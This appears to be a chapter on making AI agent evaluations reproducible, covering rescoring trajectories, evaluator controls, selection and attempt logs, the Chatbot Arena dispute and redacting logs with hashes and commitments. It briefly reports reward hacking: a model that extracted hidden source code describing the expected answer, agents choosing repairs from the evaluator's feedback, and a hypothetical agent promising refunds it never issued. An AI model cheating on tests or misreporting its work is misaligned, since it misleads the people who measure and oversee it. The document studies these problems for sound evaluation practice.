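Some evaluators don't grade every run, and a leaderboard may list the ungraded runs as failures. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran nine models on tau-bench with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one general. The evaluator graded a run only if the agent called a terminating tool or the simulated customer ended the conversation. The general scaffold often sent a last message and stopped without either happening, so the evaluator graded only 51% of its runs.

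Liu graded the missing episodes from the stored records. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43%, which erased the other scaffold's 13-point lead. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, which an agent passes if it changes nothing. But in 23 of the episodes, the agent had made the change the task required, and HAL had counted them as failures. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning in October 2026, but they left the archived scores unchanged. If HAL had published the share of episodes it graded, readers could have noticed the problem much earlier.

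Cheating raises a different problem, because reasonable people may disagree about how to count it. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
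|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

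An average score is less sensitive than a time horizon to how cheating runs are counted. If the retailer's agent had cheated in 24 of its 432 successful runs, its score would be 68% with those runs counted as failures, 70.8% with them excluded and 72% with them counted as successes. A long time horizon depends on results from a few long tasks, and when METR discarded the cheating attempts, several of the most informative tasks had no data left. A package should define cheating and mark each flagged run so that others can apply a different rule.

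### Rescoring step by step

Suppose the retailer decides to use a database check to determine whether a refund was correct, while the judge still grades the agent's message. The retailer has also tested a second agent, with model Y, on the same tasks. It can rescore both sets of 600 runs.

To version the evaluator, a package first stores read-only copies of the trajectories and final database states, with their hashes. Each recorded action should show whether the agent or the evaluator performed it. In HAL's archive, 68% of 2,334 airline records include actions that the evaluator performed while computing the correct final state. In 58 of those records, the agent called no tools, yet the record shows the whole correct sequence. When Liu replayed the records of longer tasks, 70% reproduced the original verdict as stored, compared with 92% after the evaluator's actions were removed.

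Next, the retailer runs the old evaluator on the frozen files. If this doesn't reproduce the published verdicts, apart from the judge's normal variation, something is wrong with the rescoring set-up. This step can catch serious errors. For example, tau2-bench's rescoring command recognises one type of recording by the agent's name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. It printed warnings but no error, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

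The retailer then runs the new evaluator on the same files. If both the code and the reference data have changed, the retailer should test each change separately. Liu did this for tau2-bench's banking tasks and found that all the differences came from the code.

The fourth step is to tabulate the changes:

| Old verdict → new verdict | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pass → pass | 405 | 414 |
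| Pass → fail | 27 | 12 |
| Fail → pass | 9 | 6 |
| Fail → fail | 159 | 168 |
| Old score | 72% | 71% |
| New score | 69% | 70% |

Model X's score drops by three points, and 36 of its verdicts (6%) change, 27 from pass to fail and 9 from fail to pass. Randomness in an unchanged judge should flip about as many verdicts one way as the other. If the flips were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 250 times. They aren't fully independent, because the five runs of a task tend to change together, so the retailer should also read the changed runs. It may find, for example, that the agent promised refunds it never issued.

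Finally, the retailer publishes both scores, the two evaluator versions and a list of every changed verdict. The two models have swapped places, so readers need to know which evaluator version a ranking uses. Even a correct and announced repair can change a ranking, as when the banking update moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

### When the agent sees the evaluator's feedback

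Rescoring can't show what an agent would have done with different feedback. Some coding agents write several patches, consult an evaluator and submit the patch it rates highest. If a team rescores that patch with a new evaluator, the agent still chose it using the old one. Similarly, METR can relabel a cheating attempt, but the label doesn't show whether the model would have solved the task honestly if the exploit had not existed.

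In *AuditRepairBench*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the evaluator for 60 code-repair systems and kept the tasks and agents fixed. The rankings before and after the change had a Kendall correlation of 0.74, so about 13% of pairs changed order if there were no ties. The median system moved by 3.1 places. The paper also reports seven systems with changes in the top three. Two lists of three can contain at most six systems, so this count presumably covers more than two lists.

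Four of the seven systems used the evaluator's output while choosing a repair. For example, one read the judge's explanation, and another put the verdict in its prompt. When the researchers blocked this information but kept the final evaluator the same, these four systems moved 3.2 to 4.5 fewer places between the two rankings, while the other three moved 0.6 to 1.1 fewer. In a separate test on six systems, small patches that blocked the relevant information hardly changed accuracy but reduced the movement by 62% on average, according to the paper (the figures in its table average 64%).

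This is good evidence that some rankings depend on the evaluator because it affects what the agents choose to do. The evidence is weaker for commercial agents, because the method requires access to an agent's internals, and only 20 of the 60 systems gave enough access for the main analysis. A package should state whether the agent could see any of the evaluator's output during a run. If it could, a team that changes the evaluator has to run the agent again.

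### Controls for the evaluator

Before using a new version of the evaluator, a team should run it on solutions whose correct verdicts the team knows. A reference solution must pass, and an empty one must fail. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) ran both checks on ERP-Bench, their benchmark of 300 tasks in business software. The reference solution received full marks on every task, and an agent that did nothing received zero on every task. By contrast, agents that do nothing pass 38% of the airline tasks in tau2-bench's predecessor, according to a finding the paper cites.

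On some tasks, an agent that does nothing (the empty control) leaves the database in the correct state. For example, if the retailer's policy rules out a refund, the database should stay unchanged. The evaluator therefore also has to check that the agent told the customer about the refusal.

The two controls also miss many faults. The original Pylint fix contains `get_annotation`, so it passes the narrow test that rejects other correct fixes. An empty patch fails even a weak test that accepts many wrong patches. As when testing an environment lock, a team should therefore add correct solutions other than the reference and plausible wrong ones. For the complaint about the shoes, the retailer could store a run in which the agent checks the payment history before the order, which should pass under every new version of the evaluator. It could also store a run in which the agent politely confirms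 a refund but never issues it, which should always fail.

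## Reproducible software and reproducible selection

An outsider could use the recorded model, environment and evaluator to recompute the retailer's 72% score exactly, even if the retailer had picked that score as the best of several.

Software is reproducible if the released inputs give the reported outputs. Selection is reproducible if another team can start from the original pool, apply the stated rules and recover which tasks, configurations, runs and results the first team kept. A package can have reproducible software without reproducible selection, because the released files may contain only what survived. A selection record fills that gap by listing what the team considered at each stage, what it dropped and why. The retailer's might look like this, with invented entries:

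| Stage | Choice | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task pool | 380 complaints written by staff, 900 past tickets | The full list, or its size and hash |
| Filters and splits | For the written complaints: remove 40 as duplicate or unclear, keep 40 for practice, draw 90 of the other 300 | The rules, the seed, a reason for each removal |
| Tuning | 14 versions of the prompt, tried on the practice tasks | Every version and its score |
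| Exclusions and retries | Restart a pass if the provider's service fails | The rule and the abandoned runs |
| Reported result | Average of five passes | All five scores |

### The best of five runs

The retailer's five passes scored 75.8%, 67.5%, 70.8%, 73.3% and 72.5%. If it had published only the first, with all the code, trajectories and verdicts from that pass, an outsider could recompute 75.8% from the verdicts, but nothing in the package would show that the other four passes scored lower.

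The average gain from such a choice depends on how much the scores vary. If $n$ runs vary around the same true score in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest exceeds the true score by $E_n\sigma$ on average, where

$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a run falls below $x$. The integral covers the cases in which one run lands at $x$ and the other $n-1$ fall below it, and we multiply by $n$ because any of the runs can be the highest. For five runs, $E_5$ is 1.163. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in several of the SWE-bench Verified set-ups described earlier, reporting only the best run adds 1.163 × 1.5, or about 1.7 points.

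| Runs | $E_n$ | Inflation at σ = 1.5 | Inflation at σ = 3.1 (retailer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 7.0 |

Even a rerun would seldom reveal that the published score was selected from several runs. With σ = 1.5, two unselected single runs must differ by more than about 4.2 points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. If the published score is the best of five, a new run falls more than 4.2 points below it only about one time in eleven.

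### From 19,665 sensor streams to 532 tasks

BTS-AgentBench, the benchmark built from sensor data in buildings, documents its task selection unusually well. The source data describe 19,665 streams, each a series of readings from one sensor, and Kim and Lee matched 14,422 of them to stored histories. For each of nine kinds of question, a program then combined streams with dates and times into candidate tasks. One kind asks for the average reading on a given day, another for a ranking of several units. The nine kinds total about 10.7 million candidates, though many share streams or cover nearly the same period.

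Fixed rules cut the candidate tasks to 532. For questions about averages, the rules drop the candidates with the most missing data. For comparisons between two units, they require a difference at least as large as the median difference. Quotas then allow at most 60 tasks of each kind and limit how many come from the same type of sensor or the same quarter of the year. One of the three building sites supplies all 89 test tasks. Every fifth remaining candidate, in a fixed order, goes into a development set, and the others go into a training set. Kim and Lee say they set these rules before evaluating any model, and that no model's output affected which tasks stayed. Otherwise, they could have favoured a model by dropping tasks it failed.

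Their three kinds of replay test different parts of this process:

| Replay | Starts from | Recovers | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection replay | Frozen catalogue of streams, rules, settings | The chosen tasks and their order | How the catalogue came about |
| Artifact replay | The chosen tasks' identities, sensor data | Questions, reference answers, evidence | Why these tasks |
| Trajectory rescoring | Stored runs, evaluator | Scores | What the model would do on another attempt |

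Outsiders can replay the selection only from the catalogue onward. In the graph of the buildings' metadata, one stream may be related to several measuring points or pieces of equipment. The catalogue fixes which of them represents the stream, and outsiders can't rerun that choice. A different choice might change the equipment named in a question, or make a task ambiguous so that it drops out.

A second limit is that the public replay command also takes the list of 532 chosen tasks as an input, and fails if one of them is missing or appears twice. A successful replay therefore shows that the rules generate all 532 as valid candidates, but it is weaker evidence that the rules alone would pick these 532 out of 10.7 million. An outsider could test that by running the rules without the list and comparing the results with it.

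A filter can also be fully reproducible and still distort the results. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) studied a method that saves money by testing agents only on tasks of medium difficulty, which separate good agents from bad ones most efficiently. On a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, a version of this filter that used each task's true pass rate underestimated the cost of running an agent on the whole subset by 20.4%. It skipped the hardest tasks, which cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for the medium ones. Because the rule is public, readers can work out the direction of the bias.

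### Tuning before the final run

Tuning happens before the runs that a package usually contains, so it is easy to leave out. The retailer tried 14 prompts on its 40 practice tasks. With so few tasks, the score from a single pass has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. If all 14 prompts were equally good, the winner's practice score would be about 9 points too high on average, since $E_{14}$ is 1.70. This bias does no harm if the retailer uses that score only to choose a prompt and then measures the agent on the 120 final tasks.

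If it had tried the prompts on the final tasks and published the best score, the expected inflation would have been about 5 points. Rerunning the winning prompt on the same tasks would remove the part of that inflation due to lucky runs. But the prompt might still suit those complaints better than others, and testing that requires new complaints.

Researchers can have the same problem with their methods. Srinivasan and Menzies compared several strategies for choosing an agent on a limited budget and found that successive halving usually cost the least. They acknowledge that they explored all the strategies on the same historical records, so the result doesn't establish that successive halving is best elsewhere.

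### Exclusions and retries

Kim and Lee planned 1,170 trials with three models on two sets of tasks. Of these, 45 never produced a complete run and 14 more ended without a verdict. Most of the affected trials were Gemini's. On the building tasks, Gemini passed 138 of 267 planned trials (51.7%), or 61.1% of the 226 trials with a verdict. Opus's pass rate changes much less, from 89.1% to 91.9%. Readers can calculate both rates because the paper lists passes, failures, unverified trials and blocked trials separately.

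Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, let a program decide which runs may support a claim. Their suite covers web tasks, code repairs and small browser exercises, and it stores the results as rows. The program, which they call an evidence gate, admits a row if it has:

- a task description that the software can resolve, and a named source of actions, such as a model;
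- a complete trace with a final verdict;
- the versions of the release and the data format, and a record of what a replay holds fixed;
- no flag marking it as a mere test of the software.

The gate admitted 930 of 2,114 rows and excluded 1,184. It excluded 271 stress-test rows because they lacked the labels needed for the decision they were meant to inform, and the other 913 rows because they were "not marked paper-facing".

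An outsider can rerun the gate and get the same 930 rows. But the reason given for 77% of the exclusions, "not marked paper-facing", is weak because it only records that a row lacks a mark. Zhong and colleagues do explain that smoke tests, trial data and preliminary checks stay outside the evidence for the paper. To reproduce the selection, an outsider would also need to know who or what set the mark for each row, and whether this happened before the result was known.

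Some evidence suggests that success didn't influence the gate. The admitted rows include 640 from Qwen models, and all of those runs failed. Zhong and colleagues use them to study speed and cost, where a failed run is as informative as a successful one. They also excluded 45 runs by a stronger agent from the main evidence, although 27 of those had succeeded.

A stated reason for excluding data can leave part of the exclusion unexplained. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reanalysed 2,957 stored runs of agents that handle compliance alerts and data errors. It kept 12 configurations with at least 25 cases each. It dropped two others because they had only two cases each, and a third because it was absent from the original table of results. An outsider can apply the last criterion, but it doesn't explain why the original table left that configuration out.

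Srinivasan and Menzies could choose their own exclusions because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes its traces. They extracted 58,197 records, each covering one run on one task, then removed four benchmarks with incomplete data and any run with results for fewer than half of its tasks. On the SWE-bench subset, they also dropped two of the 50 tasks so that all 34 remaining runs had the same tasks. They found that this changed no run's score by more than 2.33 points and did not reverse the order of any two runs with different scores.

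### The metric and the winner

A team that has kept every run can still choose how to summarise the results. Kim and Lee ran each of the 89 building tasks in BTS-AgentBench three times. Opus had the higher average, with 238 trials passed to GPT's 229, but GPT was more consistent, passing all three trials on 76 tasks to Opus's 67. Both metrics are sensible, so a team that chose between them after seeing the results could name either model as the winner.

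Khatchadourian's measurements leave even more room for choice, because someone could call any of three figures the agent's "repeatability". When Claude Sonnet 4 handled the same data error three times, it made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and called them in the same order in 26%. The rate of agreement also depends on the number of trials. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that all $k$ trials agree is $0.9^k + 0.1^k$, which is 73% for three trials and about 43% for eight.

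The choice of test conditions can also determine which method does better. In a separate study on web tasks, Zhong and colleagues compared two ways of managing a large batch of runs. One discards invalid or outdated samples, and the other adjusts the number of simultaneous runs according to the length of the grading queue. Discarding samples did better on an undisturbed system (0.052 against 0.045 on their measure of reward over time), but adjusting the number of runs did better under moderate load (0.045 against 0.035). The order reversed in all 12 comparisons, so a report on only one condition would have misled readers about the other.

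### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known dispute about selective reporting concerns chat models, but the same reasoning applies to agents. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 public models from 42 providers.

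Singh and colleagues found that some providers tested many variants in private and could withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta had as many as 27 private variants on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. The organisers listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers counted 205 that had quietly disappeared from the site. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

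Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputes much of this in its reply. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It also promises to state this submission rule explicitly in a future version of the policy, which suggests that the existing version did not.

The main technical dispute is over how much private testing can raise a score. According to Arena, the claim that it can add 100 points comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It adds that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping providers find their best model is good.

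Both sides can be partly right, because the best-of-$n$ calculation changes when the candidates really differ. Let the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and let voting noise add an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The highest measured rating then exceeds the average by $E_n\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. Part of this excess is real quality, and the inflation is

$$B = E_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

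The whole gain is inflation if the variants are equally good ($\tau = 0$), and nearly all of it is real if they differ by much more than the noise. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies noise of about 5 points. For 50 equally good variants to produce a gain of 100 points, the noise would have to be about 44 points, which seems implausible after thousands of votes. Arena therefore has a good case that luck alone does not add 100 points.

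A real gain helps users only if the provider releases the variant that produced it. Arena says it publishes scores only for publicly available models. Singh and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the leaderboard version is the one customers reach through the provider's API.

Arena's defence is less convincing on repeated submissions of the same model. One model received ratings of 1069 and 1054 in two tests, and Arena correctly points out that the confidence intervals overlap. But a provider that can keep the higher rating benefits from this noise. If these are the usual 95% intervals, keeping the higher of two such ratings adds about 7 points on average.

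New votes reduce the inflation. If a model starts with 3,000 votes from private testing and receives 3,000 more after release, the inflation falls by roughly half. Arena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its provider tested more than ten models in parallel. The ten-model threshold is generous, because choosing the best of ten equally good variants produces 68% as much inflation as choosing the best of 50. It would be simpler to leave votes from private testing out of the public rating.

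The selection would not be reproducible even if the rating were not inflated. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the unpublished scores. He argues that letting providers withdraw scores encourages gaming and hides how well the providers are doing at building useful models. A provider that needed 27 attempts is in a different position from one that needed two, but the public leaderboard shows only a single score for each.

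### Human judgement

People make many selections that no program can repeat. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked experts to pick claims from ten papers for the AutoMat benchmark. The experts looked for numerical results that support a paper's main findings and that a computer can reproduce. They annotated 96 candidates, and a second review removed 11, leaving 85.

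A package could record every candidate, the reason for each removal and the name of the person who decided. An outsider could then check whether the reasons fit the stated criteria, but could not repeat the experts' selection. Another panel might choose other claims from the same ten papers, and the 96 annotated candidates don't include the claims that the first panel passed over. Some of AutoMat's coauthors also cowrote several of the papers. Huang and colleagues disclose this and explain that it gave them the files and practical knowledge they needed. They also point out that somebody had already identified every claim as reproducible, so the benchmark can't show whether agents recognise a claim that isn't reproducible.

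Recording verdicts is not enough if reviewers interpret the question differently. Kim and Lee had two people review 87 stored runs and judge, among other things, whether each run met all the requirements of its task. One reviewer called 86 runs valid. The other left 85 undetermined because the reference material did not settle the question, and the two agreed on only one run. Most of the gap arose because one reviewer judged only selected checks while the other considered the full requirements.

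The two reviewers agreed on 86 of the 87 runs about whether the answers made sense, but this is weak evidence of reliability. One reviewer approved all 87, and someone who approves everything will agree with any reviewer who rarely objects. The record should therefore include each reviewer's instructions and verdicts, as it should for human graders. If the selection is especially important, a second panel can repeat it on a sample of the original pool. The agreement between the panels then shows how repeatable the selection is, just as the spread between repeated runs does for the results.

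### Preregistration, seeded sampling and attempt logs

Preregistration means depositing the study plan, with a date others can check, before collecting results. For an agent evaluation, the plan should name the task pool, the exclusion rules, the number of runs and the main metric. Khatchadourian similarly advises teams to decide before a study begins what they will record and compare.

In AutoMat, Huang and colleagues compared a specially structured agent with an ordinary one on five aspects of quality. For scientific rigour, a one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage of the structured agent, gave a p-value of 0.038. A two-sided test gave 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They report both results and say they planned the one-sided test in advance. A dated public plan would let readers verify this.

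Readers have less reason to trust a result if the team could relax its rules after seeing the data. Keeping to registered rules can be inconvenient. For example, the rules that Ding and colleagues set for their re-execution study made one extension inconclusive. Teams can still report unplanned analyses if they label them.

Seeded sampling replaces a choice with a random draw that anyone can repeat. The retailer lists its 300 eligible complaints in a fixed order and uses a recorded seed to draw 90. Even if it publishes the seed, it could have tried several and kept a favourable one. If the agent's success rate varies between complaints with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average over 90 randomly drawn complaints has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. A retailer that knew each complaint's success rate from a pilot study could expect to gain nearly 6 points by keeping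 the best of 20 seeds. To rule this out, it can publish the hash of the complaint list, then take the seed from an event it can't control, such as a lottery draw on a date announced in advance.

An attempt log records each run when it starts, so a bad result can't prevent the entry. The retailer's might read as follows, with invented entries:

| Entry | Purpose | Runs | Result | What happened to it |
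|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Prompt versions on practice tasks | 560 | 52.5% to 75% | Used to choose the prompt |
| 15 | Test of the runner | 12 | Not scored | Excluded as a software test |
| 16 | Final pass 1 | 120 | 75.8% | Reported |
| 17 | Final pass 2, stopped by an outage | 31 | 22 passed | Restarted under the retry rule |
| 18 | Final pass 2, restarted | 120 | 67.5% | Reported |
| 19–21 | Final passes 3 to 5 | 360 | 70.8%, 73.3%, 72.5% | Reported |

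The abandoned pass had a success rate of 71%, so restarting it doesn't look like an attempt to avoid reporting a bad score. Readers could not judge this without entry 17. Khatchadourian recommends giving each execution its own identifier and keeping retries distinct from the attempts they follow, because a later success can otherwise obscure an earlier failure.

His own logs lack the tools' outputs in the cases where a reader would most want to see them. The program that ran the agents rewrote its logs whenever an agent's decision changed between trials, and it left those outputs empty in the new version. When the program could not find a decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't distinguish defaults from real decisions. An attempt log should therefore only allow additions, with corrections added as new entries.

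### Objections to full logs

Keeping complete logs costs less than it might seem, because the model calls are the expensive part and have already been paid for. Srinivasan and Menzies put the cost of the calls for 34 runs on 48 tasks of the SWE-bench subset at $5,399.89. Logging the runs that did badly requires no new calls. Full trajectories do take storage and may reveal unreleased work, so someone has to check them for private content before release. But a log like the retailer's fits on a page and is enough to show how many attempts were made to get a score.

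A log is more important when evaluators save money on the runs themselves. Successive halving tests all candidates on a few tasks, drops the weaker half and repeats. On the same benchmark, it met Srinivasan and Menzies' target for a good choice for $353.62, about 6.5% of the full cost. With a very small budget, their version can eliminate some candidates before they have attempted any tasks. A results table could mislead readers about these candidates, either by omitting them as if they had never been considered or by listing them at the bottom as if they had failed.

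The stronger objection is confidentiality, because a list of 27 variants with their scores and dates could show competitors what a company is building and which approaches failed. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to test models privately before release, but they want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to a stated number of variants at a time, such as three.

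Providers would reveal much less if they published every score under a neutral label, such as "provider A, variant 14", instead of describing each variant. Delaying publication until the released model is public would also reveal less. A provider unwilling to publish every score could give only the number of attempts and the spread of their scores, which would let readers estimate the inflation with the formulas above. If it withholds even the number, readers who take its score at face value are assuming that it made one attempt.

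Ensuring that a log is complete is harder. A team that keeps its own log can leave out an attempt, and no hash or date will reveal the omission. A leaderboard that runs the tests itself has its own count of what each provider submitted, so Arena could publish these numbers without relying on the providers' honesty. For an evaluation inside a company, an auditor could compare the log with the bills for model calls. If the bills show 5,000 runs and the log lists 1,203, the company should explain the difference.

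## Redacting recorded payloads

Trajectories show what the agent did in each attempt, which even a complete log of attempts doesn't, but they often contain text that a team can't publish. The retailer could leave out the 150 trajectories from its confidential tasks, but it may be able to release part of each one by redacting the payloads, which means removing or replacing the sensitive content of messages, files and tool results.

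### Why teams withhold content

| Content | Example from the retailer's records | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The key to the model provider's API, printed in an error message | Remove it and cancel the key |
| Personal data | A customer's name and email address | Replace them with placeholders |
| Licensed text | A page of a supplier's manual that the agent looked up | Remove it and name the source |
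| Hazardous content | Working instructions for taking over a customer's account | Remove it and describe its kind |
| Unreleased test answers | The correct outcome of a complaint that the retailer will use again | Withhold it until the task retires |
| Commercial secrets | The refund amount that triggers a fraud check | Remove it or describe it in general terms |

Licensed text is easy to miss because a model may repeat it in a reply. *MutMem* (2026), a study of agents' long-term memory, uses question sets that belong to other researchers. Its public package replaces the questions, answers and passages from those sets with identifiers and hashes, and does the same for any reply from a model provider that reproduces them.

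File paths can identify people, since many contain a user's name. The release plan in *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), a study of tampering between cooperating agents, includes searching the logs for such paths, credentials, private prompts and data from outside the benchmark. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which tests language models that analyse compiled programs, supplies a command that scans the release for known identity markers. Such a scan finds only the markers on its list, so someone should also read a sample of the trajectories.

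### Keeping the event and removing the payload

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating an event's identity from access to its payload. The proposal is meant for research agents, where a reviewer may want to trace a claim in a paper back to an experiment. Each record keeps its identifier, type, time and links to earlier records, while the payload can stay in a private store. If a team deleted the whole record instead, a reviewer could not tell private evidence from missing evidence.

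This invented event comes from a confidential task in which the agent looks up a customer's ticket:

| Field | Private original | Payload removed | Details replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 97-3-04 | 97-3-04 | 97-3-04 |
| Run | Task 97, pass 3 | Task 97, pass 3 | Task 97, pass 3 |
| Type | Result of ticket lookup | Result of ticket lookup | Result of ticket lookup |
| Time | 5 June 2026, 10:14:08 UTC | 5 June 2026, 10:14:08 UTC | 5 June 2026, 10:14:08 UTC |
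| Follows | 97-3-03 | 97-3-03 | 97-3-03 |
| Payload | Ticket 482913: Maria Keller, maria@example.com, paid €90 twice on 28 May | Removed | Ticket `TICKET_1`: `NAME_1`, `EMAIL_1`, paid €90 twice on 28 May |
| Reason | None | Customer's ticket | Personal data |

The retailer needs the third column if it is banned from publishing any part of a ticket, and can use the fourth if the ban covers only details that identify the customer. Either version shows that the agent received a result before it issued a refund. If the record were removed entirely, the trajectory would go straight from the lookup to the refund, and a reader might conclude that the runner had lost an event.

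Some missing data were lost rather than redacted. Nguyen's *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) presents a kit for testing small coding agents, along with the results of thousands of runs. Nguyen deliberately withholds the prompts, but also discloses that the result rows for one group of runs, in which the agent solved 18 of 30 tasks, could not be retrieved. Without the paper's explanations, readers couldn't tell the lost data from the withheld data.

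Yin and colleagues also want each package to include a list of payloads with their hashes or addresses, and a validator's report that accounts for every redaction. Their paper is a proposal, and they say that the records are useful only if they make reviewing easier. They suggest testing this by having people review papers with and without the records.

The remaining fields can still reveal sensitive information. Someone who saw Maria Keller complain on social media at 10:10 might connect her to a live support run at 10:14. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026), which describes how to document the use of AI in research papers, removes timestamps altogether so that reviewers can't identify the researchers. Replacing timestamps with the seconds since the start of the run would hide the date but keep the order and duration. With commercial secrets, the events themselves may be sensitive, because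 a competitor could learn a procedure from the order of the agent's tool calls.

### Placeholders, pseudonyms and the redaction log

A typed placeholder shows what kind of text the team removed. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part of a transcript, both before and after replacing the transcript's names, email addresses and similar details. The method's accuracy barely changed in seven of nine set-ups and fell slightly in the other two. An analysis that relies on the names themselves would probably lose more accuracy.

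If every order number becomes `ORDER`, readers can't see whether the agent refunded the order it had looked up. With consistent pseudonyms, they can see, for example, that it looked up `ORDER_1` but refunded `ORDER_2`. The retailer should use the same pseudonyms in all five runs of a task, so that readers can compare the runs, but new ones for each task. Reusing pseudonyms across tasks could let readers collect everything about one customer and perhaps identify her. The table that links pseudonyms to originals has to stay private.

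Redaction should be done after the run, on a copy of the record, because an agent that receives redacted input is doing a different task. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) removed sensitive details from prompts before a model answered them. Judging models preferred the answer generated from the original prompt in 75% to 80% of comparisons. The paper describes this loss in quality as modest, which may be fair for a private chat, but the loss would distort an evaluation.

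The safest way to redact a trajectory is to mask the sensitive words and leave the rest unchanged. *RedacBench* (2026) compared using GPT-4.1 to mask text with having the same model rewrite it. Masking kept 82% of the non-sensitive information, whereas rewriting kept 55% after one round and 44% after two. The rewritten text was easier to read, but 3.36% of its statements had no support in the original. Readers can't recognise these statements without the original, whereas they can see where text has been masked.

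The team should also publish a redaction log, which could look like this:

| Event | What the retailer removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 97-3-04 | One name, one email address, one ticket number | Personal data |
| 97-3-09 | Whole payload, a page of a supplier's manual | Licensed text |
| 102-1-06 | One API key, since cancelled | Credential |

Even small changes belong in the manifest. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which labels the steps in agents' records, replaced machine-specific file paths in two old scripts. Its manifest lists both changes and includes the hashes of the original and released versions.

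### Why a plain hash can undo a redaction

A published hash of the original payload links the public record to the private one. If the retailer later shows an auditor the ticket, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the published value. A hash hides long, unpredictable texts well, but not a six-digit ticket number, which has only a million possible values. An attacker with an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds and look for the match. A longer hash would not help because the number of possible inputs stays the same.

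Hashing the whole payload can be just as risky if most of it is public. Suppose the retailer masks only the ticket number in event 97-3-04 and publishes a hash of the original text. The attacker can insert each of the million possible numbers into the visible text, hash each result, and identify the ticket number by finding the hash that matches the published one.

A similar attack might work on the packages in *Inspectable AI for Science*, which replace full prompts and responses with hashes. Nobody can reconstruct a manuscript from the hashes, but the packages include the prompt templates, so someone who already had a draft could insert its text into a template, hash the result, and compare it with the recorded hash. A match would confirm which manuscript was used and could reveal who wrote it.

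A keyed hash prevents such guessing by adding a secret key $k$ to the calculation:

$$t = H_k(m),$$

where $m$ is the ticket number and $t$ is the published tag. Without the key, an attacker can't calculate the tag for any guess. The same ticket always gets the same tag, so the tags can also serve as consistent pseudonyms. The drawback comes when an auditor wants to check a single record. The auditor needs the key to recompute the tag, and can then test guesses against all the other tags as well.

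A commitment avoids this by using a new secret for each payload. The retailer draws a random number $r$ of 256 bits and publishes

$$c = H(r, m).$$

An attacker who doesn't know $r$ can't identify the ticket number by trying all million possibilities, because $r$ has $2^{256}$ possible values. To disclose one record, the retailer gives the auditor $r$ and $m$ for that record, and the auditor recomputes $c$. The other records stay secret. The retailer can't claim afterwards that $m$ was a different ticket, because it would need a second pair of inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one for a modern hash function.

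| Method | Can outsiders test guesses? | Do equal values look equal? | Can the team disclose one record safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keyed hash | Not without the key | Yes | No |
| Commitment | Not without $r$ | No | Yes |

A package can use both pseudonyms, to show which values are equal, and a commitment for each payload. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks and logs agents' actions, stores commitments to sensitive values in its log so that the operator can disclose the values later without keeping personal data in bulk. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also allows disclosure one event at a time, but by encrypting the payloads.

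Commitments also help when a customer asks the retailer to erase her data. Once the retailer deletes $r$ and $m$, nobody can recover the ticket from the published $c$. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what agents may do, similarly clears old payloads, marks their rows as redacted and logs the redaction. Each row's hash covers the previous row's hash and a digest of the payload, so an auditor can still verify the sequence after the payload is cleared. If those digests are plain hashes, though, someone could still guess short payloads from them after erasure.

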